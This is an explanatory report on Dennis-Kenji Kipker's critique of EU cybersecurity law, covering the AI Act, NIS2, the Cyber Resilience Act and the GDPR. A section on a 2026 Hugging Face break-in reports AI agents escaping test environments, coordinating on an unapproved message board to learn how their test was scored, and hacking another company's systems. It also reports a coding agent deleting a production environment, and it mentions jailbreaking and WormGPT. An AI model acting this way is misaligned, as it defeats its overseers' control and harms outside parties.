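# Dennis-Kenji Kipker on the EU AI Act, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

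## Who is Dennis-Kenji Kipker, and what do the four laws require?

Dennis-Kenji Kipker is a German professor of IT security law, which covers what organisations and manufacturers must do to protect computer systems from attack. He often comments on the European Union's digital legislation. He argues that the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, will not by itself protect anyone from attacks that use AI, and that European law spreads cybersecurity duties across too many statutes, definitions and authorities.

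Besides the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), three other laws are relevant here. The NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) requires organisations in certain sectors to manage cyber risk. The Cyber Resilience Act, or CRA (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), sets security requirements for hardware and software. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (Regulation (EU) 2016/679), protects personal data. A company can have duties under all four, sometimes because of a single product.

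### Career and roles

Kipker earned a law diploma in 2011 and a doctorate in 2015, both at the University of Bremen, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law. The university's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, lists him as an external lecturer in law. His professorship is at a separate institution, Hochschule Bremen, the city's university of applied sciences. It appointed him honorary professor of IT security law from 1 October 2021, as the University of Bremen reported in *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker new Honorary Professor at the HSB*.

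Premium Speakers' agency profile, *Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, describes him as founder and scientific director of the cyberintelligence.institute in Frankfurt. Other profiles translate the second title as "research director". The Riga Graduate School of Law's staff list, *Viesprofesori un vieslektori*, names him as a visiting professor for data protection and IT security law. The agency profile doesn't mention the Riga post, so it is hard to tell how active it still is.

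Nearly every profile says he also advises the German government and the European Commission, but none lists the mandates. He wrote a 32-page statement, *Cybersicherheit* (2023), for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 25 January 2023. It covers which German authorities are responsible for cybersecurity and what instruments they have. KuppingerCole's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, a conference profile from 2024, also lists him as a member of an expert group on the space sector at the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. He joined the digital advisory board of gematik, the agency responsible for Germany's digital health network, in 2024.

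Kipker also has business roles. *Are Employees Thinking Before Sending Sensitive Company Data to LLMs?* (Pandagle, 2025) introduces him as a board advisor of Nord Security, the company behind the privacy service NordVPN. In July 2024, the German security provider Myra announced that he had joined its advisory board (*Dennis-Kenji Kipker joins the Myra Advisory Board*). He is also of counsel, meaning an affiliated adviser rather than a partner, at the law firm reuschlaw. His current projects, according to reuschlaw's *Prof. Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker*, include strategy consulting for international companies that must prepare for the new EU cybersecurity rules, and "streamlining" the provisions of NIS2, the CRA and Germany's law on critical infrastructure. These interests are relevant to judging his views, though they don't all favor the position he takes, since he argues for simpler rules and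 complicated ones bring a law firm work.

His standing among specialists rests more on reference works. Hochschule Bremen lists a legal handbook on cybersecurity (2020, second edition 2023), a co-edited commentary on information security law, and the *International Cybersecurity Law Review*, where he has been editor-in-chief since 2020.

### What each law attaches to

Each of the four laws has a different trigger: a system and its use, an organisation, a product, or the handling of personal data.

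The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Most of the Act does not apply to a model that sorts spam, but the same model sold to rank job applicants is a high-risk AI system and must meet the strictest requirements short of a ban. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has fewer duties.

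Article 15 contains the main security duty, which applies only to high-risk systems. They must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. The article covers attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning (corrupting the training data), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 sets a separate cybersecurity duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

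NIS2 applies to organisations, whatever technology they use. As a directive, it binds companies only through national law, which in Germany means the BSI Act. In his February 2024 talk *Quo vadis, Cybersecurity?*, Kipker listed eleven sectors of high criticality, such as energy, banking and health, and seven further ones, such as food, waste and manufacturing. Within these sectors, whether an organisation is covered usually depends on its size. His slides give the lower threshold as 50 employees *and* more than €10 million in turnover or balance sheet. This is slightly too narrow, because 50 employees alone are enough under the EU's definition of a medium-sized company. Some organisations are covered at any size, for instance because a failure would endanger public order.

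Article 21 of the directive requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures against cyber risk. The minimum measures include risk analysis, incident handling, backups, staff training, encryption and supply chain security, so an organisation has to look at its suppliers as well as its own network. Germany's 2025 bill, Bundestag *Drucksache 21/1501*, incorporated these measures into the BSI Act and varied their strictness by category of organisation.

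Around 4,500 organisations fell under the BSI Act before the reform, according to Euro Security's *Cybersecurity law* (2025). Kipker expected the reform to add about 30,000 more, which he called a very cautious estimate, and to raise compliance costs by roughly €1.65 billion a year. He also told his audience that the measures held few surprises, so on his account NIS2 mainly requires more organisations to do what careful ones already did.

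The CRA applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or network. Most of the obligations fall on the manufacturer, and importers and distributors must check that it has met them. The first part of Annex I requires products to be sold with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. The second part requires the manufacturer to keep a list of software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply security updates after the sale, as a rule for at least five years. When the CRA was still a draft, Kipker called it the "spider in the web" because it connects to many other acts, including NIS2 and the AI Act.

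The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which includes storing information about an identifiable person and nearly anything else done with it. It binds the controller, who decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures that fit the risk, and mentions encryption, pseudonymisation, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing. The GDPR does not cover a stolen database of machine temperatures unless someone can link the readings to a person.

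### Fines

For most companies each cap is the higher of two figures, a fixed sum and a share of worldwide annual turnover.

| Law | Cap for breach of the main security duty | Highest cap in the law |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | €15 million or 3% | €35 million or 7%, for banned practices |
| NIS2 | €10 million or 2% for essential entities; €7 million or 1.4% for important entities | The same |
| CRA | €15 million or 2.5% | The same |
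| GDPR | €10 million or 2% | €20 million or 4%, for example for breach of the basic principles |

Under NIS2, "essential" entities are chiefly the large organisations in the high-criticality sectors, and most others in scope are "important". Member states may set a higher maximum fine than the NIS2 figure, but not a lower one. The GDPR's lower cap may not apply after a data leak, because secure handling of data is also one of the basic principles in Article 5, and an authority that relies on that article can impose a fine of up to 4%. The AI Act caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of the two figures. An amendment of July 2026 extended this treatment, for breaches such as those of Article 15, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.

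### The timetable in December 2026

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018. The other three laws are at different stages.

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law. In February 2024, Kipker guessed that Germany would do so around the end of that year. The Bundestag did not pass the law until 13 November 2025, and it entered into force on 6 December 2025, according to SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). German organisations in scope have had to comply with it for a year.

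The CRA entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products they sold earlier. Manufacturers' other obligations, including those in Annex I, apply from 11 December 2027.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same new dates.

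This regulation is the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, the package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The legislators said they postponed the deadline because the technical standards that providers need to prove compliance were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

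Other parts of the AI Act already apply, such as the bans on certain practices and the rules for general-purpose models. But no provider of a high-risk system has to comply with Article 15 yet. For Annex III systems, that duty and most of the CRA will start to apply nine days apart in December 2027.

### An example: AI in the electricity grid

Suppose a German manufacturer sells a system that forecasts the load on an electricity grid and reroutes power before cables and transformers overload. The system consists of software and the controllers it runs on. A regional grid operator with 400 employees installs it in its substations and control room. The system logs each decision with the meter readings it was based on, and those readings include customer numbers.

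The AI Act applies because Annex III covers AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The manufacturer is the provider and the grid operator is the deployer. Under a definition that the European Parliament and Council rewrote in July 2026, a component counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. Preventing overloads, which can start fires, fits that definition well.

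A system that only reduced energy losses would seem to count as "performance optimisation", which the amended Article 6 excludes. But the article still covers such a system if its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception seems likely to apply to software that can switch live power lines, whatever purpose the manufacturer states in the manual.

The CRA applies because the controllers and their software connect to a network, which makes them a product with digital elements. The manufacturer is again responsible. NIS2 applies to the grid operator, which works in the energy sector and is well above the size threshold. The operator must examine the security of what the manufacturer delivers as part of its supply-chain duty. NIS2 may also cover the manufacturer's own factory and office networks, since the directive's manufacturing sector includes makers of electronic equipment.

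The AI Act will require the system to record events automatically and the operator to keep the logs for at least six months. Because these logs contain customer data, the operator is a controller under the GDPR and must secure them under Article 32. If the manufacturer reads the logs on the operator's behalf during remote maintenance, it becomes a processor and must also comply with Article 32.

Under the AI Act's transitional rule, as the European Parliament and Council explain it, one unit lawfully on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model from the high-risk requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A manufacturer that sells its first grid system in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged in 2028 without meeting those requirements. The CRA also exempts products already on the market unless someone substantially modifies them, but EU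 product law generally applies to each unit separately. A controller that leaves the factory in 2028 would have to meet Annex I of the CRA in full, even if the AI inside it never had to meet Article 15 of the AI Act.

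## Why does Kipker think legal rules alone will not bring security?

Kipker made his case most fully in December 2024, in a talk at cyberevolution, a security conference in Frankfurt. He said his topic was "why the EU AI Act will not protect us from cybercrime". The Act had entered into force four months earlier, and he spent much of the talk arguing against the hopes politicians had attached to it.

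### The 2024 talk

He opened with a December 2023 social media post by Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner. Breton had called the political agreement on the Act historic and described the law as a launchpad for European start-ups. Kipker doubted both claims. According to the transcript from KuppingerCole, the analyst firm that ran the conference, he told the audience that he had already objected in early 2024 in an article for the German business daily *Handelsblatt*. He said he had explained there why European AI regulation is not enough, called it naive to expect the Act to succeed internationally, and left it to industry to choose its strategic partners. Ciobanu (2024), who covered the conference for the trade publication The Paypers, understood him to mean that the Act will not become the global standard.

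He then noted that attackers use AI too. He cited press reports from late 2023 about criminals using AI, and the accounts that OpenAI shut down in February 2024 because state-backed hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using them. In his view, AI makes experienced criminals more efficient and lets beginners write phishing emails or deploy ransomware. Attackers can strike from many systems at once, so a company's staff can hardly spot everything in time.

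The evidence in the talk was mostly headlines, but later developments fit his warning. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the BSI expected Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities, to have significant effects on the threat situation. Ladner (2026) writes in *Gegen KI-gestützte Angriffe hilft am besten eine KI-gestützte Abwehr* that by December the BSI was calling Germany's security situation "tense to critical" for the first time. This overall rating can't show how much of the danger comes from AI.

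Kipker thought AI had a dark side, as other technologies do. Cryptocurrencies, for example, made payments across borders easier but also helped money launderers. He said much the same of encryption, 3D printing and the internet, and concluded that the AI Act is no more historic than any other technology law.

Kipker called the AI Act administrative law, meaning rules that authorities enforce against companies that want to do business lawfully. The Act sorts AI into risk categories, imposes transparency duties, and sets up authorities, market monitoring and penalties. Criminals do not care about such rules. His examples were WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals without the safeguards of ordinary ones, and jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that an ordinary chatbot gives help it should refuse. He said neither the companies nor the regulation could deal adequately with all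 of these risks.

Companies therefore have to defend themselves, and he wanted them to use AI for it. Such software can flag unusual patterns in network traffic and apply what it learned from one attack to similar ones. It can also isolate infected machines or block malicious traffic automatically, which shortens the response time. He closed with four theses:

1. Whether the benefits of AI outweigh its dangers is a purely hypothetical question, because the answer depends on one's perspective. The dangers are considerable either way.
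2. Neither legislators nor authorities can reliably protect organisations from new AI threats. Every company must act for itself, which can mean fighting AI with AI.
3. States have limited means to regulate and punish attacks that cross borders, so prevention inside companies is more promising than punishment afterwards.
4. AI is just another way to attack, and companies must counter it with state-of-the-art technical and organisational measures.

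The last thesis is worded much like the laws themselves. Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of NIS2 both require technical and organisational measures that take account of the state of the art. A company covered by either law must therefore already do much of what Kipker recommends instead of relying on the AI Act. This makes his case much stronger against the AI Act as a defence against crime than against legal rules in general. He seems to agree, since in the conference preview *Tackling AI-Driven Cyber Risks* (2024) he wanted NIS2 and the CRA to work together with AI-based monitoring.

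Kipker gave less evidence for his advice to fight AI with AI. He listed what such tools can do, but gave no figures on how much better they protect a company than conventional measures such as installing updates promptly and testing backups. The advice is also popular with the security industry. Ladner published a version of it from an adviser at KnowBe4, a security company, and Kipker is a board advisor of Nord Security.

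### What he expects from regulation

Kipker said in the same talk that "we need AI regulation" but that people should not expect too much of it. He was more generous in an interview at the conference, The Paypers' *Dr. Dennis-Kenji Kipker explains why European AI regulation falls short*, where he called the Act the first in the world to take a holistic approach to AI safety and security and said it also addresses how companies manage AI internally. He also said that many countries were watching whether Europe would succeed. That is hard to reconcile with calling hopes for the Act's international success naive, unless he meant that they would watch and then decide against it.

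Most of his practical advice in the interview concerned employees' use of AI rather than criminals. He said that fewer than half of German institutions had an AI policy, without naming the survey, and urged companies to adopt one before they deploy AI. He said employees need to know that they must double-check results and must not paste sensitive information into a chatbot. He told Pandagle in May 2025 that he had often seen employees enter business secrets into language models, unaware that another user might later receive them. He thought companies had to enforce their guidelines as well as train employees.

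He advised banks to train their own models on their own data, so that they could understand and control the decisions. He acknowledged that a bank cannot simply reuse data it collected for a contract without breaching data protection law. He also counted fraud detection and algorithmic trading among the high-risk uses of AI in finance, which is wrong if he meant the Act's own categories. Annex III of the Act covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but it expressly excepts those that detect financial fraud, and it does not list algorithmic trading.

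His view of NIS2 is similar. In Compliance's March 2025 interview *Wie steht es um die Cyber-Resilienz?*, he said that NIS2 alone will not make companies more secure across the board. He still considered it indispensable because it gives thousands of companies a first reason to look more closely at cybersecurity. He called the digital supply chain the most urgent danger. Companies rely more and more on cloud services and hardly notice how vulnerable they become if an essential one fails. NIS2 can reduce that weakness if a company builds it properly into its organisation. He also said that no regulation can anticipate every risk of a technology, though rules that leave room for technical change can make it more trustworthy.

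### The NIS2 list of measures

Kipker's sharpest criticism of NIS2 concerns the ten minimum measures in Article 21, which section 30 of the German draft copied almost word for word. In his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2024), a written statement to the Bundestag's interior committee, he wrote that the selection seemed arbitrary and that some measures did not suit every company that would have to adopt them, though he didn't say which. He also objected that the draft left terms such as "cyber hygiene" undefined, so a company could not tell how this duty differed from the others. In his view, the list also gave the impression that a company could comply by buying individual products, when security depends on continuously assessing and managing risk.

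He wanted the Bundestag to leave the list out and require only risk management according to the state of the art. Industry associations could work out standards for their own sectors and agree them with the BSI.

Article 21 only partly supports Kipker's complaint about products. Most of its ten items are policies or procedures, such as a policy on risk analysis and a requirement to assess whether the organisation's measures work, so the list already contains much of the process that Kipker wants instead. The item that most resembles a list of products to buy, on multi-factor authentication and secured communications, applies only "where appropriate". Kipker is right that the articles do not define cyber hygiene. A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble gives examples such as software updates and network segmentation, but a company would have to know to look there.

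His remedy also has a legal problem. Article 21 says that the measures "shall include at least" the ten items, so a country that dropped them would risk failing to implement the directive. Kipker acknowledged that Germany had limited room, but replied that some member states do not refer to the list in their statutes and leave the details to lower-level rules. That could satisfy the directive only if the lower-level rules covered the same measures, and companies would then find much the same list in another document. The Bundestag kept the list in the law it passed in 2025.

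There is also a good practical argument for a list. A company with 60 employees and no security department may not know where to begin if the law requires only "appropriate" risk management. With a list, it can at least check whether it has a backup plan and trains its staff. A supervisor can ask for the same things without first arguing about what the state of the art is. In its position paper on the Digital Omnibus, DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, describes smaller companies as overloaded with regulation and asks for uniform definitions and practical guidelines. It does not defend the NIS2 list itself, but companies that want clear definitions and guidelines are unlikely to be happier with a general clause.

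Kipker's objections imply opposite changes, since the law should be less specific if the list is too rigid but more specific if "cyber hygiene" is too vague. In one answer to Compliance in March 2025, he said that he wanted more openness to different technologies and that the list created more uncertainty than clarity and led to poor implementation. He gave no figures to support this, and none could have come from Germany, which did not yet have a NIS2 law.

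By November 2025, Kipker was asking for definite rules, at least in data law. In *Digitaler Omnibus* (2025), he called for clear technical and organisational requirements, and in *Commentary on the Digital Omnibus*, he wrote that a reform with clearly defined minimum standards could even help innovation. These views are most consistent if he accepts a legal minimum but thinks the EU wrote this one badly. His proposal for sector standards fits that reading best, since a standard for hospitals can be both precise and suited to hospitals.

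He made a similar distinction between good practice and legal duty on attack detection. The German draft required operators of critical facilities to run systems that detect attacks. Kipker asked why the law should single out this measure, which can be expensive, over others that a risk assessment might recommend. Weeks later, at cyberevolution, he praised AI tools that detect attacks. The two positions are compatible only if companies buy such tools without being legally required to. That is a lot to hope for, because he expected NIS2 to reach tens of thousands of companies, many of which needed a first reason to think about security.

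### Whom the AI Act can reach

The AI Act's duties fall mainly on the companies that build and sell AI, so whether it helps against attacks depends on what those companies have to do. Criminals ignore the Act, but it could still make their attacks harder, just as a building code that requires solid doors makes burglary harder.

The AI Act's aims, under Article 1, include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights from the harmful effects of AI systems. Fighting crime was never its main purpose. In the lines Kipker showed his audience, Breton promises clear rules and help for start-ups, but not protection from hackers. To some extent, Kipker is refuting a claim that the Act's supporters had not made.

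Article 15 protects high-risk AI systems from attackers, but it does not protect a company that receives a phishing email written with AI.

Article 55 comes closer to addressing Kipker's worry. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's recitals list offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, eight months after the talk.

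Jailbreaking is therefore a weaker example than it seemed in 2024. It exploits a known company's product, and if the model is powerful enough, the law now requires that company to work against misuse. Kipker also cited the accounts that OpenAI closed in February 2024 as evidence that hackers use AI, but the closures show that a provider can cut off some hackers, which is a problem for his argument. No provider can catch every misuse, though, so his claim that regulation reduces risks without eliminating them still holds.

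WormGPT is the better example. Someone can download a freely available model, remove its safeguards and sell access anonymously. Many such models are below the threshold of Article 55. Even if a model is above it and the original provider complied with the Act, the provider cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. The anonymous seller may well count as a provider under the Act, but authorities cannot fine the seller if they cannot find them. Kipker's argument gets stronger as freely available models improve.

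### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without any criminal behind the attack. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI agents and cybersecurity*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, and the test was ExploitGym, which researchers at one of the society's institutes helped to develop. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

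Kipker's premise that attackers do not care about EU law does not explain this case, because OpenAI does business in Europe and has a great deal to lose from a fine or a sales ban.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest article of 10 August, Kipker (2026) discussed an AI that had left its secure environment during a trial and entered an outside network, a description that fits this case. He mainly blamed human error and a lack of technical safeguards, and rejected the idea that a thinking machine had made its own decision. This explanation leaves a larger role for regulation than the 2024 talk did, because a legislator can require safeguards around a dangerous test and an inspector can check them at a company with a known address.

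Still, Article 55 had been in force for almost a year and did not prevent the break-in. Hugging Face had to depend on its own defences, as Kipker says every company must. The break-in was a weak test of deterrence, though, because the Commission could not evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale or fine their providers until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

The Act may also fit such systems poorly. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, argue that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind, meaning systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight. They find critical gaps in five areas, including misuse and oversight. Their examples include a coding agent at Amazon that deleted a live production environment in December 2025, again with no criminal involved.

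Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly as early as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. A fine or an order to change how they test would be the first good evidence that the Act can do something about attacks by AI.

The companies may have a defence. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". Much will depend on whether the models were already on sale, and on whether a laboratory test still counts as one after the agents have broken into another company's network. If the lawyers are right, the Act would indeed have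 offered no protection in this case, but because of an exemption that the EU's legislators wrote and could amend.

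## Where do the laws duplicate work, and what would Kipker change?

Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in the grid controllers from the earlier example. Part of the region loses power for five hours, and the attacker copies logs containing customer numbers and meter readings. The operator and the manufacturer have to work out which authorities to notify while their engineers are still restoring the system.

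### Reporting after an attack

| Duty | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Grid operator | Significant incident | In Germany, a joint office of the BSI and the civil protection agency BBK | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | 6 December 2025 in Germany |
| CRA, Article 14 | Manufacturer | Actively exploited vulnerability, or severe incident affecting the product's security | National incident response team and the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, through one platform | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or a month after the notification (incident) | 11 September 2026 |
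| GDPR, Article 33 | Grid operator, as controller | Breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Manufacturer, as provider | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 |

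The first three duties already apply, and the fourth will apply once the rules that classify a grid system as high-risk take effect. From then on, an operator that identifies a serious incident will also have to inform the manufacturer and the market surveillance authority.

Besides notifying the authorities, the operator must tell customers about the leak if it puts them at high risk, under Article 34 of the GDPR. The CRA also requires the manufacturer to warn affected users of its controllers.

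Braun, Grützmacher and colleagues (2026) use much the same case in *Structural Challenges of EU Digital Legislation and Targeted Simplification*, a paper by the Weizenbaum Institute and the German Society for Law and Informatics. They write that one cyberattack can trigger duties under all four laws, and that the overlap takes time and resources without protecting anyone better. In the grid example, though, no company has all four duties. The operator reports under NIS2 and the GDPR, and the manufacturer under the CRA and later the AI Act. The authorities also need different information, the BSI on how the attacker got in and the data protection authority on whose data leaked. The duplication is that each company describes the same events twice, in different forms and by different deadlines.

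The AI Act limits some of this duplication. Under Article 73(9), a provider of an Annex III system that has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law must report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The article doesn't list the equivalent laws. The CRA may be one, but its reports cover weaknesses in a product while the AI Act's cover harm, so a manufacturer can't be sure. Even if the CRA counts, the leak might still need a report, because data protection is a fundamental right. The power cut may not need one at all. It lasted five hours, and the AI Act requires a report only if the disruption was "irreversible" or the cut seriously hurt someone or badly damaged property or the environment.

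Braun and colleagues list other overlaps besides reporting. The GDPR requires a register of data processing, and the AI Act requires logs. Both laws require risk assessments, and the GDPR, the AI Act and the CRA each have their own security requirements. A company can obey all these rules at once, but it does similar work several times. For instance, a bank that scores borrowers with AI will need a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act and usually a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, although the AI Act lets the bank build its fundamental rights assessment on the data protection one.

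According to the paper, it is worse when two rules may conflict and the law provides only that one applies "without prejudice to" the other. Companies then have to wait for the courts to settle the question, which can take years.

### The statement of October 2024

In his statement to the Bundestag criticising the NIS2 list of measures, Kipker also objected to the number of reporting channels. He welcomed reporting in stages and the joint office of the BSI and the BBK. But he pointed out that other authorities also receive reports, such as the Federal Network Agency and the financial supervisor BaFin, and that a security incident can also be a data breach. He thought it was no longer reasonable to expect companies to use numerous channels with different formal requirements and to work out which one applied on which legal basis.

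Kipker proposed one office that would forward each report to every responsible authority, including the data protection authorities if necessary, with no further work for the company. He expected this to make companies more willing to accept the reporting duty and to get reports to the right place sooner. He also wanted governments to coordinate easier reporting routes for companies active in several member states.

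The idea had a precedent in German energy law. Before the NIS2 reform, grid operators had to report to the BSI, which had to forward their reports to the Federal Network Agency. A recital in NIS2 also encourages member states to set up a single entry point and to use it for GDPR reports. Kipker did not say who would be liable if the office forwarded a data breach report too late to meet a company's 72-hour deadline.

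His second complaint was about the bill's definition of a significant incident, which included any that could cause considerable material or "immaterial" damage to others. Kipker wrote that nobody could tell what immaterial damage meant in IT security law or how to separate it from a data breach, so companies would report too much. The phrase comes from Article 23 of NIS2, so Germany could explain it but could hardly drop it. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission had set thresholds for significant incidents at cloud providers and some other digital companies, but not at grid operators. One threshold is a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

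He had a stronger case where Germany had invented its own terms. The bill called NIS2's "essential" entities "particularly important" and added a category for operators of "critical facilities". Companies were unsure whether the stricter requirements for such a facility covered the whole organisation or only the facility. Kipker wanted to adopt the EU's terms and drop the extra category, because risk management must already account for how much damage a failure would do. He also wanted one central term to replace the law's mix of "information security", "IT security", "cybersecurity", "network security" and several others.

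Kipker did not always follow his own advice. The bill introduced *Schwachstelle*, the word for a vulnerability in the German versions of NIS2 and the CRA. He preferred the older German term *Sicherheitslücke*, or at least wanted to keep both. A manufacturer would then have reported a *Schwachstelle* under the CRA while the BSI Act called it a *Sicherheitslücke*.

### Who should receive the reports?

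Kipker also criticised the boundaries between authorities. Banks and insurers have their own EU law on digital resilience, DORA, and he wrote that they already struggled to tell whether the BSI or BaFin was responsible. The bill required the two authorities to cooperate and exchange information. Kipker wanted the bill to also require them to resolve any overlap a company raised with them.

He found a similar weakness in data protection. If the BSI's checks of federal IT revealed that a violation had led to a data breach, the bill required it to inform the data protection authority only when the breach was "obvious". Kipker thought a possible breach should be enough, and that the restriction probably violated EU law. Article 35 of NIS2 supports his view, since it requires authorities to tell data protection authorities about violations that "can entail" a reportable breach.

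Kipker's main institutional concern was that the BSI belongs to the interior ministry's portfolio, which also includes police and intelligence agencies. Those agencies sometimes need security flaws to stay open, for example to read messages on a suspect's phone. A company that reports an unpatched flaw to the BSI therefore has to trust that nobody in the same portfolio will exploit it. Kipker wanted the law to state that the BSI may use and pass on reports only to improve security. He also wanted the BSI to have to document and justify any decision to withhold a warning, and an instruction from the ministry would not be enough. He further objected that the bill required the BSI to base its decisions on scientific and technical grounds only when dealing with federal ministries, not companies.

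Kipker cited no case in which the BSI had passed on a reported flaw for use in an attack. But the concern has become more pressing because, since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, often before a fix exists. NIS2 and the CRA give the BSI more information and powers without changing its position.

But an independent BSI with power over tens of thousands of organisations would be harder to hold to account, because no minister would answer to parliament for it. Kipker's narrower proposal, to limit by law what the BSI may do with reports, avoids this problem. Such a limit also matters for his proposed single reporting office, which would collect even more sensitive information in one place.

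### What he added in November 2025

Kipker's second statement, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557* (2025), concerned a different bill, Germany's umbrella law on critical infrastructure, meant to implement an EU directive on the physical resilience of critical facilities. He repeated most of his earlier criticism. He wanted operators normally to file one report, which the joint office would forward automatically. This time he named the BSI, the BBK, BaFin, the Federal Network Agency and the Federal Criminal Police Office as the authorities that should exchange data. He didn't list data protection authorities, but he wanted the government to examine whether the portal could take in reports to other supervisory authorities.

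He also went further than in 2024:

- Operators should have a "one-stop shop" for questions about implementation as well as for reports. The state would do the coordinating.
- Authorities should send something back, such as situation reports and recommendations, and warn other operators at risk. Kipker thought companies would report more willingly if they learned something from it.
- Reported information should have protection modelled on the rules for state secrets, with limits on access, storage and use.
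- A company that has registered under the BSI Act should not have to register again.
- The constitution should secure the BSI's role.

Kipker called the bill's maximum fine of €500,000 far too low and asked for caps based on turnover, as under NIS2. But he wanted fewer reports of near misses, and suggested deleting a passage that covered incidents which merely "could" disrupt a service, or making it more precise. Deleting it would have achieved little, because the EU directive itself covers incidents with the potential to disrupt an essential service significantly.

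By then the Bundestag had passed the NIS2 law, which adopted few of his 2024 proposals. It includes the joint office of the BSI and the BBK, which he had welcomed, but a grid operator must itself still notify the data protection authority. The law keeps "immaterial" damage, the "particularly important" entities and the separate category for critical facilities. The BSI remains under the interior ministry. The law lets companies disregard "negligible" business activities when they check whether they are covered. Kipker called that term unclear and doubtful under EU law.

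### The plan for a single EU entry point

The European Commission proposed something close to his reporting office in November 2025, in the data and cybersecurity part of the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". Simon and Kálmán's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that ENISA would run one entry point for reports under NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the directive on critical entities and the EU's law on electronic identification. The Commission would also give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a breach under the GDPR, and would require a report only if the breach was likely to put people at high risk.

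The plan covers the CRA only in part and does not include the AI Act. ENISA would build the entry point on the CRA's reporting platform. A manufacturer's report of a severe incident under the CRA could also satisfy its own NIS2 duty if it contained the required information. In the grid example, the operator could file its NIS2 and GDPR reports in one place, but the manufacturer would still have to file its AI Act report separately. The extra day under the GDPR would not help the operator much, because the NIS2 early warning would still be due within 24 hours.

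A presentation in the files of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, estimates that the entry point would save about €41.5 million a year. This assumes that it halves reporting costs for 160,000 NIS2 organisations, saving each about €260. Kipker's cost estimate for the German NIS2 reform is about €55,000 a year for each additional organisation. On these numbers, reporting is a tiny share of what cybersecurity law costs a company. The savings estimate leaves out the many companies that report only under the GDPR, and money may be the wrong measure because the forms are due when security staff are busiest.

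Governments liked the goal more than the proposed design. According to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*, several rejected an entry point run by ENISA because they considered it complex and a possible risk to national security. More than a dozen, including Germany and France, supported a compromise in which ENISA would only set up an information point. A later Council of the EU agenda mentions a new Article 23b on a *national* entry point. In comments on the draft, one government opposed wording that would imply a single technical interface, while Denmark told the Council it would have preferred stronger simplification.

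A national entry point would be closer to what Kipker proposed for Germany in 2024. It would be less useful to the multinational companies he also had in mind, which might have to use a different entry point in each country.

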